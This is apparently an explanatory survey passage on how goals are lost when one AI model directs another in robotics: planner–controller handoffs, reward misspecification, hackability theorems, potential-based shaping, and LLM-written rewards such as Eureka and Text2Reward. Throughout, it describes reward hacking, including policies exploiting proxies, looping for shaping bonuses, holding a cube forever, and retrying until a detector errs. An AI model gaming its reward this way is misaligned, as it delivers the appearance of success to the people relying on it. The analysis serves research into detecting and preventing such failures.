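# How goals get lost when one AI model directs another

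## What passes between the components, and three ways a goal is lost

Many robots and other AI agents run on more than one neural network. A large model that processes text and images determines what should happen, and a more specialised model carries it out. The two are often trained separately before an engineer connects them. For example, a company may train the large model on web pages and photographs, while a laboratory trains the specialised one on recordings of robot arms. The user's goal has to pass from one network to the other as a number, a sentence or a picture, and it can get lost on the way. The *handoff* is the point where one component's output becomes another component's objective or instruction. The *message* is whatever passes between them at that point.

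Suppose a person tells a robot to open the middle drawer of three. The robot grips a handle and pulls competently, but it opens the upper drawer. *CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gave robot arms a task of this kind and examined this type of error, which it calls a *wrong-object failure*, in which the robot performs the requested action on an object the instruction did not name.

### Learning from reward and from demonstrations

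Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error. At each step the agent observes its surroundings, and its *policy*, a rule that is usually a neural network, picks an action. A *reward function* gives a number to what the agent does. Training adjusts the policy to make the sum of these numbers as large as possible on average. The sum from step $t$ onward is the *return*, which Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, writes as

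$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, and $\gamma$, the *discount factor*, is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. In Murphy's example $\gamma$ is 0.99, so a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 after 15 steps and 0.84 after 17. This tiny difference can decide what the agent learns, because training has no other measure of what anyone wants.

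*Imitation learning* uses no reward. People steer the robot through a task and record its camera images, the instruction and the actions they chose. *Vision-Language-Action (VLA) Models for Unmanned Aerial Robotics and Bimanual Manipulation* (Sa, Park and colleagues, 2026) describes the simplest version, behavioural cloning, as minimising the average squared difference between the policy's action and the demonstrator's. This formula doesn't measure whether the robot completed the task, such as opening a drawer.

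A *vision-language model* (VLM) takes images or video together with text as input, and is trained on internet-scale collections of both. It becomes a *vision-language-action model* (VLA) through further training on robot demonstrations, until it outputs robot actions. *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) presents Google DeepMind's newest VLA, released in November 2026.

### Components trained apart

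A *planner* turns a task into subgoals, and a *controller* turns a subgoal or instruction into actions such as motor commands. In many current robots, the planner is a VLM and the controller is a VLA. G0 is one such system. *Leap-VLA* (2026) describes it as two full models, each with its own vision-language backbone, connected through subtask instructions.

Components are separately trained if, before the handoff, neither has learned from the other's outputs or been corrected to account for the other's errors. The planner hasn't learned which sentences this controller handles badly, and the controller hasn't been trained on this planner's phrasing. When a reward model directs a policy, the policy does learn from the scores it gets, but the reward model stays frozen and nobody corrects it on this policy's attempts. Components that work well on their own can therefore fail together. *Online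 Self-Training for Co-Adaptation in Hierarchical Diffusion Policies* (2026) uses the term "coupling mismatch" for a planner whose steps suit the task but exceed what the controller can execute, or a controller poorly fitted to the subgoals this planner tends to send.

Builders accept this because robot data are scarce. Sa and colleagues count a little over a million episodes from 22 kinds of robot in Open X-Embodiment, the largest open collection of robot demonstrations, which took more than 20 institutions to gather. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) point out in *Physical AI* that every real attempt takes time, equipment and often a person to reset the scene, and that a failed one may break something. A VLM already has general knowledge about drawers, kitchens and the word "middle" that nobody had to demonstrate on a robot.

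Some builders turn the VLM itself into the controller. However, *What Matters in Orchestrating Robot Policies* (Hu, Shridhar and colleagues, 2026) notes that training a VLM on robot actions often badly damages its ability to reason, which is a reason to keep an undamaged VLM as the planner. Keeping the planner and controller separate is also convenient because the planner can be swapped. *Decoupling Planning and Control for Instructable Agents* (2026) presents a design in which any instruction-following VLM can serve as planner over the same lightweight controller.

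Speed has the same effect. *Neuro Inspired Robotics* (Zhang and Deng, 2026) reports that joint motors expect a new target at least 50 times a second, while one pass through a VLA takes 50 to 300 milliseconds, so the controller has to predict a short run of actions at a time. Planning can be slower still. On a two-armed robot tested in *Fast Plans, Faithful Actions* (Xie, Ma and colleagues, 2026), one plan took 1,094 milliseconds to generate and the arms spent 71% of the running time waiting, until a new decoding method cut the generation time to 125 milliseconds. The usual solution is to run the planner rarely. Hu and colleagues recommend that a controller on a fixed schedule work for four to eight seconds between planner checks, which is long enough for it to open the wrong drawer before the planner can correct it.

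### Rewards, subgoals and verdicts

The most compact message is a reward. Robometer, a current *reward model* (a trained network used as a reward function), takes eight frames from a *rollout*, one recorded attempt at a task, and in the set-up of Luo and colleagues it returns the probability that the task has succeeded by the last frame. A language model can also write a reward function as program code. Either way, the receiver gets only a number, with no explanation of what it measures. *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (Liang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) sorts 114 methods by what their outputs estimate. The outputs called rewards include success probabilities, completion percentages, preferences between two attempts and expected future returns. A 0.8 might mean "probably done" from one model and "four fifths of the way there" from another.

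A subgoal contains more information. It can be a sentence, an image of the scene as it should look, or a *waypoint*, which in Xie and colleagues' system consists of a target position for the joints, a gripper state and a duration. Gemini Robotics ER 2, a VLM that Google DeepMind released in July 2026, plans a task in steps and then passes motor execution to "any given lower level" VLA (Hansen and Xu, 2026, *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*). Being able to use any VLA is a selling point, but it also means the planner may direct one it has never been used with.

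The same model also watches the video feed and gives a verdict on whether each step is complete, so that the robot can move on or try again. A component in this role is called a *success detector*. If it also reports what went wrong, its message is called a critique. When the developers had ER 2 sort video frames into five levels of progress, it was right only 57.4% of the time, though it still beat the competing models they tried. Hu and colleagues found that a success detector with moderate error still worked well for deciding when to call the planner back, but performance fell considerably once the error grew large.

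### Misspecification, exploitation and ignored messages

*Misspecification* means that the message does not express the intended goal. For rewards, it can be defined exactly. Let $r^*$ be the reward that would capture what people want, and $\tilde r$ the *proxy reward* used in training instead. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, call the proxy misspecified whenever it does not preserve the order in which $r^*$ ranks outcomes. Suppose $r^*$ is 1 if the middle drawer is open and 0 otherwise, while $\tilde r$ is 1 if any drawer is open. The proxy still ranks an open drawer above a closed one, and it matches $r^*$ on most clumsy attempts, because nothing opens. But it is misspecified because it gives the wrong drawer the same reward as the middle one, and the point of the instruction was which drawer to open.

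*Exploitation* occurs when training or search raises the proxy reward through such errors. If the robot needs 15 steps to open the upper drawer and 17 to open the middle one, the rewards by Murphy's arithmetic are 0.86 and 0.84, so the best policy under this reward opens the upper drawer every time. A difference in difficulty would have a larger effect. If the gripper holds the upper handle nine times in ten and the middle handle six times in ten, the expected reward for the upper drawer is 50% higher than for the middle one, before discounting.

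A misspecified reward need not lead to exploitation. Liang and colleagues distinguish between using a reward to pick the best of several finished attempts, which only requires it to rank them correctly, and using it in training, where the policy optimises against it. Some writers use the stricter term "reward hacking", which Wang and colleagues, following earlier work, define as optimising the proxy in a way that makes true performance worse. That definition can be too narrow, because in Luo and colleagues' drawer experiment, training increased both correct openings and wrong-object failures.

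Exploitation can happen without training. If a robot retries until its success detector passes an attempt, each retry gives the detector another chance to score a failure as a success (a *false positive*). If the detector passes one failed attempt in ten, its errors are independent, and the robot never succeeds with the middle drawer, the chance of a false "done" within ten tries is $1 - 0.9^{10}$, or about 65%.

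An *ignored message* is correct but has little or no effect on what the receiver does. For example, the planner writes "open the middle drawer" and the controller disregards the word "middle". Training may not remove this fault. Xie and colleagues, who tested for it directly, explain that the controller usually also sees the camera images and the original instruction, and if each scene in its training data goes with only one target, it can predict the right action without using the planner's message. If the demonstrators always opened the upper drawer of a particular cabinet, the image of the cabinet is enough to predict the motion. A controller that ignores the word for the drawer then gets the same behavioural cloning score as one that uses it, and the difference shows only when someone asks for another drawer. More training on a narrow set of demonstrations may make the problem worse.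 In tests by Hu and colleagues, the controller with extra training on demonstrations from the test simulator itself did worst under a planner, probably, they think, because it had become worse at following instructions.

All three losses can befall any of the messages, although some of the combinations are easier to picture than others.

| Message | Misspecification | Exploitation | Ignored message |
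|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | Any open drawer scores 1 | Training settles on the upper drawer, which pays the same for less effort | A correct bonus for the middle drawer is too small, beside other reward terms, to change the policy |
| Subgoal | The planner writes "open the upper drawer" | Training pays the controller for matching a goal image, and an open upper drawer matches well enough | The planner writes "open the middle drawer" and the controller opens the one it knows from training |
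| Verdict or critique | The detector reports success when the upper drawer is open | The robot retries until the detector makes a mistake in its favour | The detector reports the wrong drawer and the planner goes on to the next step |

### Lost goals and ordinary incompetence

Sometimes the message is right and the controller acts on it, but the drawer stays shut because the gripper slips off the middle handle. The goal hasn't been lost in this case. The controller can't do the task, and the remedy is more practice or a better gripper. A coupling mismatch is a borderline case. If the planner chooses a sensible step that this controller can't carry out, the failure counts as incompetence under the definitions above, though a planner that took the controller's limits into account might have chosen an easier route.

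The usual measure in robotics is the success rate, the fraction of attempts in which the robot completes the task, and it cannot separate these cases. Two robots that each open the middle drawer in 60 of 100 attempts get the same score, even if in the other 40 one slips off the correct handle and the other opens the upper drawer. Gao and colleagues make a similar point about a gripper that closes without securing a cup. The record shows a missed grasp, but the cause could be a stale position estimate, an unsuitable grip or a late command.

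Replacing the planner's messages with correct ones can help show whether those messages are causing the robot to fail. *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) reports a system that failed every trial of a pick-and-place task with a cup or a box. When given subgoals that people had defined by hand, it succeeded in 80% of trials with each object, so it could already carry out the steps. Another system given the same subgoals succeeded in only 20% and 10% of trials, so better messages were not enough for that system. *Mind the Gap* (2026) applies the test to a simulated pushing task, where subgoals taken from recorded data raised success to 73.3%, and puts most of the blame for the system's failures on the subgoals that the system generates.

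If correct messages do not help, the result is harder to interpret, because the controller may be unable to open the middle drawer or may be ignoring the word "middle". One way to distinguish these is to change "middle" to "bottom" in the same scene and see whether the arm moves differently.

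## Mathematical results on acting under another model's reward or subgoal

A controller that responds perfectly to every message can still fail because of what the planner or reward model sends it. Mathematics can predict some of these failures before anyone trains a robot, but the predictions rely on assumptions that real systems only partly meet.

### Two goals behind one message

Suppose users want the middle drawer half the time and the upper drawer the other half, and the planner writes "open the drawer" in both cases. Let $q$ be the probability that the controller opens the middle drawer when it gets this sentence, and assume that it otherwise opens the upper one. The sentence is the same for both kinds of user, so $q$ is the same too, and the chance of success is

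$$\tfrac12\,q + \tfrac12\,(1-q) = \tfrac12 .$$

The controller can always open the middle drawer, always open the upper one or choose at random, and it will be right half the time. If it sometimes opens nothing, it does worse. In general, let $p(g)$ be the probability that the user has goal $g$, and let $M(g)$ be the message that the planner sends for that goal. The controller's best bet is the likeliest goal behind each message, so

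$$P(\text{success}) \le \sum_m \max_{g:\,M(g)=m} p(g).$$

If each of three drawers is equally likely to be the target and the same sentence is used for all of them, success can't exceed one third, even with more practice or a better gripper. Using a separate sentence for the bottom drawer raises the limit to two thirds.

The same argument applies to rewards. If a reward function gives 1 for any open drawer, the training process gets the same rewards whichever drawer the user meant, so it has no basis for producing different policies. Wang and colleagues describe reward models in general as a lossy compression of what people want. In their example, a flawed evaluator gives a valid proof and a fabricated argument the same score.

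The bound assumes that the controller learns about the goal only through the message. In many robots, the controller also receives the user's original instruction, which includes the word "middle". It can sometimes infer the right drawer from the scene too, for instance if the other two are locked. And if users ask for the middle drawer nine times in ten, a controller that always opens it succeeds 90% of the time, so success rates alone may hide the problem.

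Distinct messages don't guarantee success either. A planner that always writes "upper" for the middle drawer and "middle" for the upper one preserves all the information, so the formula allows 100% success. A controller that interprets the words literally will get every request wrong. But a controller trained on this planner's messages could learn to swap them back.

### When a better proxy score can mean a worse result

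Most proxy rewards do distinguish good behaviour from bad to some extent, so the next thing to ask is whether an increase in the proxy can come with a decrease in the true reward. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, turned this into a definition. Write $J_r(\pi)$ for the expected return of policy $\pi$ under reward $r$. A true reward $r^*$ and a proxy $\tilde r$ are *hackable* over a set of policies if the set contains two policies, $\pi$ and $\pi'$, with

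$$J_{\tilde r}(\pi') > J_{\tilde r}(\pi) \quad\text{and}\quad J_{r^*}(\pi') < J_{r^*}(\pi).$$

A proxy reward and the true reward are unhackable over a set of policies if no switch between policies in the set can raise the proxy while lowering the true reward.

"Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking" gives the example of a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. If the robot only chooses which rooms to clean, a proxy that rewards cleaning the attic and the bedroom but omits the kitchen is unhackable. A proxy that rewards cleaning only the attic is hackable, because it ranks a clean attic above a clean bedroom and kitchen together. Whether a proxy can safely ignore small differences in value also depends on the numbers. If the rooms are worth 1, 1.5 and 2 respectively, a proxy that assigns 1 to each is unhackable. If the kitchen is worth 3 instead,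 the same proxy is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the other two rooms (worth 2.5) above cleaning the kitchen alone.

In the drawer task, whether the true reward and the proxy form an unhackable pair depends on which policies are allowed. Suppose the gripper never slips and the robot has three policies: do nothing, open the upper drawer, or open the middle drawer. The true reward gives them 0, 0 and 1. The any-drawer proxy gives them 0, 1 and 1. The proxy scores the two drawers equally, but it never reverses the true order, so the two rewards are unhackable on this set of policies.

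Now suppose the robot chooses at random, opening the upper drawer with probability $u$ and the middle one with probability $m$. The true return is $m$ and the proxy return is $u+m$. Moving from $u=0.3, m=0.3$ to $u=0.6, m=0.2$ raises the proxy return from 0.6 to 0.8 but lowers the true return from 0.3 to 0.2, so the same two rewards are now hackable.

Skalse and colleagues proved that this happens almost always. Over the set of all stochastic policies, meaning policies that may choose their actions at random, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank every policy identically or if one of them gives all policies the same return. The proof starts from the fact that expected return is linear in how often a policy does each thing:

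$$J_r(\pi) = \sum_{s,a} d_\pi(s,a)\, r(s,a).$$

Here $d_\pi(s,a)$ is the discounted number of times that policy $\pi$ takes action $a$ in state $s$. We can picture each policy as a point whose coordinates are these counts. All points with the same return lie on a flat surface. In the drawer example, these surfaces are the lines $m = \text{constant}$ for the true reward and $u+m = \text{constant}$ for the proxy.

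If a policy gives every action a positive probability, small changes to those probabilities can move its point in every direction that the visit counts allow. If the two surfaces through the point cross, some policy lies in the wedge between them where one return is higher and the other is lower. The rewards can therefore be unhackable only if the surfaces coincide and both returns increase in the same direction. Because returns are linear in the visit counts, this relationship holds at every point, so the two rewards must rank all policies the same way. Multiplying a reward by a positive number preserves this ranking, and so does the kind of reward shaping described below.

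Considering only policies that score nearly as well as possible on the proxy doesn't make unhackable pairs possible, since these policies still fill a region with volume. Unhackable pairs can exist over a finite list of policies. For example, *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves that a repaired reward and the true one are unhackable, but only over two policies, the best one under the repaired reward and a reference policy.

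Hackability is a weak warning, because a proxy counts as hackable if it and the true reward rank even one pair of policies in opposite orders, however small the loss and however unlikely training is to find the reversal. Skalse and colleagues call this definition arguably too strict. It would count a dishwashing robot's proxy as hackable because some policy solves climate change and leaves the dishes dirty. They also cite experiments in which hand-built proxies led to reward hacking in five of nine settings, so a flawed proxy often does no measurable harm. The theorem does rule out making a proxy completely safe by leaving out a few details, though it covers only finite numbers of states and actions.

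### A small average error and a large loss

Before using a reward model, developers usually check its scores against human labels on a set of recorded attempts. A good result doesn't limit *regret*, the difference in true return between the best possible policy and the one that training produced.

The gripper from the earlier example holds the upper handle nine times in ten and the middle handle six times in ten. If the existing policy reaches for the middle handle in 99 attempts out of 100 and for the upper handle in one, on average it opens the middle drawer in 59.4% of attempts, the upper drawer in 0.9%, and no drawer in the rest. A reward model that accepts any open drawer is therefore wrong on 0.9% of attempts, and its scores have a correlation of 0.98 with the correct scores.

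However, the best policy under this reward model always reaches for the upper handle. It scores 0.9 and never opens the middle drawer. A policy that always reached for the middle handle would have succeeded 60% of the time, so the regret is 0.6, the largest possible. The reward model's errors were rare in the recordings only because the old policy rarely reached for the wrong drawer.

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) bases its definition of reward hacking on this situation. A proxy must correlate with the true reward on the behaviour of some base policy, and it is hackable if optimising it gives a lower true return than the base policy had. In the paper's traffic simulation, the proxy is average vehicle speed, which correlates with short commutes when people drive normally. The optimised self-driving cars blocked the motorway's on-ramps, which sped up the traffic already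 on the motorway but left everyone else stuck.

They also proved a limit on the loss. Let $\pi_0$ be the base policy, $\rho$ the correlation under that policy, and $\sigma$ the standard deviation of each reward under it. Then

$$\frac{J_{r^*}(\pi)-J_{r^*}(\pi_0)}{\sigma_{r^*}} \;\ge\; \frac{1}{\rho}\left(\frac{J_{\tilde r}(\pi)-J_{\tilde r}(\pi_0)}{\sigma_{\tilde r}} - \sqrt{(1-\rho^2)\,\chi^2}\right).$$

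$\chi^2$ measures how far the new policy's behaviour has moved from the base policy's. It equals the ratio of each outcome's new frequency to its old one, averaged over what the new policy does, minus 1. In the drawer example, wrong openings rise from 0.9% to 90% of attempts, so $\chi^2$ is about 89. The formula then allows the true return to fall by up to 1.22 standard deviations. The actual fall is 1.21, so the bound is almost exact here, and a correlation of 0.98 gave very little protection.

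Laidlaw and colleagues use the inequality to choose a penalty that keeps $\chi^2$ small during training. In the traffic simulation, the base policy's true return was about −2,280. Training on the proxy alone lowered it to −57,380, while training with the penalty instead raised it to −1,150. The theorem doesn't guarantee such an improvement. It also requires an estimate of $\rho$, and getting one requires labelling some attempts with the true reward.

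The choice of attempts to label matters as well. Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026), in *How to post-train on a surrogate*, studied language models trained against an automated judge, with a penalty for moving away from the original model. They bounded the regret of this training, counting the penalty as part of the objective:

$$\text{regret} \;\le\; \frac{\beta}{2}\; C \;\operatorname{Var}(r^*-\tilde r).$$

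Here $\beta$ is the strength of optimisation, and the variance is the judge's error on the sample of outputs that experts have labelled. The coverage factor $C$ is the largest ratio between how often an optimised model produces an output and how often that output appears in the sample. A huge $C$ allows a huge regret even when the judge's error is small.

They illustrate this with a model that produces a bad output 1% of the time. The true reward is 0 for a good output and −1 for a bad one, but the judge gives good outputs 0 and bad ones +1. The judge's mean squared error is only 0.04. Under their formulas, training raises the share of bad outputs to 60% at $\beta=5$ and to 99.6% at $\beta=10$.

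Labelling more of the original model's outputs is a slow way to find the problem. Suppose there are 100 different bad outputs, each appearing about once in 10,000 samples, and the experts' labels correct the judge only on the outputs they have labelled. After 7,000 labels, with 95% confidence, training at $\beta=10$ still produces bad outputs at least 96% of the time. Dandapanthula and colleagues propose a sampling method that favours outputs an optimised model might produce. With this method, about 1,540 labels are enough to correct the judge on every bad output with the same confidence. The method assumes that the true reward lies within a known distance of the judge's, which they admit usually can't be verified.

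Average error can also make a reward model look worse than it is. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Pointwise or Pairwise*, analyse single choices, such as picking one answer to a prompt, and note that the decision depends only on differences between the options' scores. If a reward model scores every outcome in a dim kitchen 0.095 too high, its mean squared error there is about 0.009, the same as that of the any-drawer model above. But the robot still chooses the same drawer, so the two models differ greatly in regret. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) reports a milder version of this in experiments, where reward models of similar accuracy degraded by different amounts when policies optimised against them.

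### Shaping that preserves the best policy

One kind of added reward can be badly wrong without changing which policy is best. Reward shaping adds intermediate rewards to a task reward to speed learning, but it can create new goals if done carelessly. For example, a robot might get 1 for opening the drawer, which ends the attempt, and 0.1 each time the drawer moves outward. If it rocks the drawer back and forth forever, earning the bonus every second step, it collects about 5 in total at a discount factor of 0.99, far more than it earns by opening the drawer. In an early experiment, a simulated bicycle rider learned to ride in circles for much the same reason.

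Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, showed how to prevent this. Choose any function $\Phi(s)$ that gives a number, the *potential*, to each state. Whenever the agent moves from state $s$ to state $s'$, add the shaping reward

$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

Over an attempt of $T$ steps, the discounted shaping rewards add up to

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\big[\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\big] = \gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0).$$

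The potentials of the states in between cancel in a telescoping sum, because each is added when the agent arrives and subtracted when it leaves. If the task goes on forever and the potential is bounded, $\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)$ shrinks to zero. This leaves $-\Phi(s_0)$, which is the same for every policy that starts in the same state, so the ranking of policies doesn't change. If the attempt ends after finitely many steps, setting the final state's potential to zero has the same effect.

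With potentials, rocking the drawer earns nothing. If the potential is 0.1 with the drawer slightly open and 0 with it closed, the robot gains $0.1\gamma$ by pulling and loses 0.1 by pushing one step later, which is worth $-0.1\gamma$ after discounting. Ng and colleagues also proved that, conversely, any change to the reward other than rescaling it or adding a potential-based bonus can make a suboptimal policy look best in some environment, unless one assumes more about the environment.

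### Using a language model's scores as potentials

In *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback*, Hounwanou, Eze and Gaba (2026) applied this theorem to a language model that directs a separately trained controller. The language model writes a list of subgoals and scores, from 0 to 1, how close the current state $s$ is to completing the current subgoal $g$. Multiplying the score by a constant $c$ gives a potential $\Phi(s,g)$. They conclude that the scores can be arbitrarily wrong without changing the set of optimal policies, although bad scores can slow learning by any amount.

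They checked the claim by comparing all four policies in a small problem. The problem has three states in a row, a reward of 1 for reaching the last one, and a penalty of 0.1 for an action that returns the agent to the start. With $\gamma=0.9$, the best policy moves forward twice and is worth 0.9. It remained the best under every potential they tried, including one with values ten to twenty times as large as the task reward.

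The check is narrower than the claim because the problem contains no subgoals. It also shows that the final state's potential can affect a policy's value. With a potential of 1 everywhere, the best policy's value becomes $0.9 - 1 + 0.81 = 0.71$. The 0.81 is the final state's term $\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)$, which has not vanished because the attempt lasts only two steps. This leftover term is harmless in a problem with only one possible ending. If opening the upper drawer also ended the attempt, and the language model mistakenly gave that ending a high potential, the term could outweigh the reward for the middle drawer.

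Hounwanou and colleagues also tested the planner by itself on 20 tasks in MiniGrid, a set of simple grid worlds. They used Qwen-2.5:14b, a fairly small model from 2024, and compared its plans with handwritten lists of subgoals. A subgoal counted as matched if the planner's version contained at least half of its main words. All 20 plans were readable, but on average they covered only 54.8% of the handwritten subgoals. The plans averaged eight steps, compared with about 3.6 in the handwritten lists, and about five steps per plan matched no handwritten subgoal.

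The planner then directed a controller in a task where the agent must pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. In three training runs, the agent never advanced past its first subgoal. The completion test looked for phrases such as "pick up" and "unlock the door", but the planner wrote subgoals like "Move down to reach the wall". The test therefore never marked a subgoal complete, and the controller kept receiving the first one. The combined system succeeded in 9.3% of attempts, compared with 28.1% for a controller trained without a planner. The confidence intervals overlap and the runs were short, so the comparison is weak evidence about which design is better. It also doesn't test the shaping theorem, because the experimenters had switched shaping off to save computing time.

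### What happens when the subgoal changes

Hounwanou and colleagues state their result for subgoals that change during an attempt, but their shaping formula doesn't telescope in that case. The derivation that follows is not in their paper. Let $g_t$ be the subgoal in force at step $t$. Their algorithm scores both the state before the step and the state after it under the old subgoal:

$$F_t = \gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1},g_t) - \Phi(s_t,g_t).$$

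Adding these up with discounting gives

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t F_t = \gamma^T\Phi(s_T,g_{T-1}) - \Phi(s_0,g_0) + \sum_{t=1}^{T-1}\gamma^t\big[\Phi(s_t,g_{t-1})-\Phi(s_t,g_t)\big].$$

The last sum is zero as long as the subgoal stays the same. Each time the subgoal changes, the agent keeps the state's potential under the old subgoal minus its potential under the new one. When the agent has just finished a subgoal, the state has a high potential under that subgoal and usually a low one under the next, so the agent in effect receives a bonus for completing subgoals. If it can make the subgoals repeat, it can collect this bonus repeatedly.

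Suppose the planner sends "grip the handle" whenever the handle is free and "pull" whenever the robot is holding it. This rule depends only on the state, so it meets the proposition's conditions. Let $\gamma=0.9$, and let the potential be 1 when the robot holds the handle under the subgoal "grip the handle" and 0 otherwise. Opening the drawer gives a reward of 1 and ends the attempt. The robot can grip and then pull, or alternate forever between gripping and releasing.

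| Policy | Task reward alone | Next state scored under the old subgoal | Next state scored under the new subgoal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grip, then pull the drawer open | 0.90 | 1.80 | 0.90 |
| Grip and release forever | 0 | 4.74 | 0 |

With the old-subgoal formula, each grip earns 0.9, and a robot that grips every second step collects a total discounted reward of $0.9/(1-0.81)=4.74$. The best policy under the shaped reward never opens the drawer. If the open drawer also had a potential of 1 under "pull", opening it would be worth 2.61, still less than 4.74. Multiplying the potentials in the table by a constant $c$ removes the problem only if $c$ is below about 0.23.

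In the published algorithm, the plan normally moves forward, so a finished subgoal returns only when the planner writes a new plan. With $\gamma=0.99$ and a new plan every 20 steps, gripping and releasing is worth about 5.4, while opening the drawer is worth 1.98. With a new plan every 1,000 steps, the interval used in the key-and-door experiment, gripping and releasing is worth 0.99, less than opening the drawer.

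Scoring the next state under the new subgoal, using $\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1},g_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t,g_t)$, makes the sum telescope again, because the state and the subgoal together act as a single larger state. *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping* (Devlin and Kudenko, 2012) addresses a related gap in earlier proofs, which assumed that a state's potential never changes. Its solution follows the same principle, that each state keeps the potential it had when the agent reached it.

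But the agent now loses its accumulated potential when it completes a subgoal and the next one starts from zero. One fix is to add the number of subgoals completed so far to the potential. The robot then earns 0.9 for gripping the handle and loses 1 for releasing it a step later, a loss worth 0.9 after discounting, so it gets credit for progress but gains nothing by repeating it.

Even with the correct formula, the theorem guarantees only that shaping preserves the optimal policy for the original task reward. In the grid worlds, the simulator provides that reward because it can check whether the agent has reached the goal. Many robots have no such signal, and a reward model's score may be the only reward they train on. The guarantee also doesn't cover systems such as Eureka and Text2Reward, in which a language model writes the reward code. If the task reward is 1 for opening any drawer and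 the upper one is easier to open, potential-based shaping will preserve the policy of opening the upper drawer, even if the user wanted the lower one.

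## Training experiments with reward functions written by language models

When a language model writes a reward as a program, as in Eureka and Text2Reward, a simulator runs the program at every step of training, and the controller learns from the numbers it returns. *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026) gives practical reasons for using code: it runs quickly in many parallel simulations and people can read it, while a large reward model takes a lot of computation to query and is hard to correct. A person who reads the program might notice that it rewards opening the wrong drawer, but many other errors show only in the behaviour of a controller trained with it.

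### How Eureka writes a reward

In 2023, Ma, Liang and colleagues introduced Eureka, which used GPT-4 to write reward functions. GPT-4 is old now, but researchers still copy Eureka's procedure or compare later systems with it.

1. A script extracts the parts of the simulator's source code that define what a reward function can read, such as joint angles and object positions. It leaves out any existing reward code. GPT-4 receives this extract and a short description of the task.
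2. GPT-4 writes 16 different reward functions. Each must report its separate terms as well as the total. For a hand that turns an object, one term might reward the right orientation and another might reward keeping the fingertips close.
3. The system trains a policy on each function that runs without crashing.
4. A *fitness function*, which measures success at the task, scores the policies. The reward function behind the best policy wins the round.
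5. GPT-4 receives the winning function with a summary of its training run, which lists the value of each term and the fitness score at several points. It then writes 16 revisions, in which it may change a constant, replace a formula or add a term.

For each task, Ma and colleagues ran five independent searches of five rounds each, so GPT-4 wrote 400 candidate rewards per task. The summary in step 5 helps because a fitness score alone doesn't show which term is at fault. When Ma and colleagues removed the values of the separate terms from the summary and left only the fitness score, performance on one set of tasks fell by 28.6% on average.

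The researchers tested Eureka on 29 simulated tasks with ten kinds of robot. Its rewards beat those written by human experts on 83% of the tasks, with an average normalised improvement of 52%. They matched or beat the experts' rewards on 15 of 20 difficult tasks for a pair of robot hands. The researchers also used Eureka to train a simulated hand to spin a pen, rewarding the hand first for turning the pen to random orientations and then for going through a spinning sequence. The comparison put Eureka at some disadvantage because it used training settings that had been tuned for the human rewards in earlier research. But each result is the best score among ten checkpoints of a training run, so a policy that learned the task and then lost the skill would still receive its highest score.

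### The success measure picks the winner

In Eureka, GPT-4 writes the reward functions, and a fitness function supplied by people is used to judge them. For the two-handed tasks, the fitness function was the benchmark's own test of success, which returns 1 or 0. The fitness function also produced the final grades, so the 83% result means that Eureka found code that did better on the measure it had used in its search.

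A correct fitness function removes many of the language model's mistakes. If one of the 16 programs rewards opening the upper drawer and the fitness function checks the middle one, that program's policy scores zero and the search rejects the program. If the fitness function accepts any open drawer, the search can favor a mistake. With the gripper from the earlier examples, a program that sends the robot to the upper drawer gets a fitness of 0.9 and one that sends it to the middle drawer gets 0.6, so the search selects the program for the wrong drawer.

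A search can find such a program even if GPT-4 rarely writes one. Suppose 2% of the reward programs it writes favour the upper drawer. The chance of at least one among 16 independent samples is $1-0.98^{16}$, or 28%, and among the 80 first-round samples of five searches it is 80%. A larger search finds better rewards if the success measure is good, but it is also more likely to find a loophole if the measure is bad.

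Ma and colleagues acknowledge that the fitness function may not match what people want. In one experiment they replaced the automatic summary with written comments from a person who watched a simulated humanoid learn to run. They then showed 20 users videos of the resulting policy and the one from the ordinary search. Most preferred the policy trained with human comments, which ran a bit slower but had a steadier gait, so the fitness function evidently didn't capture everything that people cared about.

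*Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* (Cardenoso and Caarls, 2025) describes LEARN-Opt, which does without a human-written measure of success. Language models read a description of the system and the task, write their own measures of performance and use them to rank candidate reward functions. The paper reports results comparable to Eureka's or better, although the average candidate failed and finding good ones took several runs. LEARN-Opt saves people the work of defining success for each task, but it also removes an independent check, since a model that misreads "middle" could write the same mistake into both the reward and the test of success.

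### Who checks the code

In *Text2Reward* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2024), GPT-4 can write any program as the reward function, working from an expert's description of the simulator as a set of Python classes. After training, a person watches videos of the policy and says what is wrong, and GPT-4 revises the code. Even without this feedback, the code did about as well as expert rewards on 13 of 17 manipulation tasks.

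In a manual check of 200 generated programs, 13% of those written without an example in the prompt contained errors that stopped them from working, such as a reference to a property that didn't exist. With an example, 10% did. Running the code and returning the error messages to GPT-4 removed nearly all of these errors. But a program that rewards the wrong drawer still runs, so running the code can't reveal that mistake.

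One of their tasks was to place cube A on cube B and let go. In the first reward function, a robot that held cube A in the right place earned about 3 per step: 1 for having its gripper at the cube, 1 for gripping it and 1 for the cube's position. Letting go successfully earned 5. A clumsy release that left the cube out of place or moving earned only about 1, so the robot had to risk a lower reward to discover the higher one. If the attempt ended on success, holding on for two more steps would earn more than letting go. The trained robot stacked the cube and never released it.

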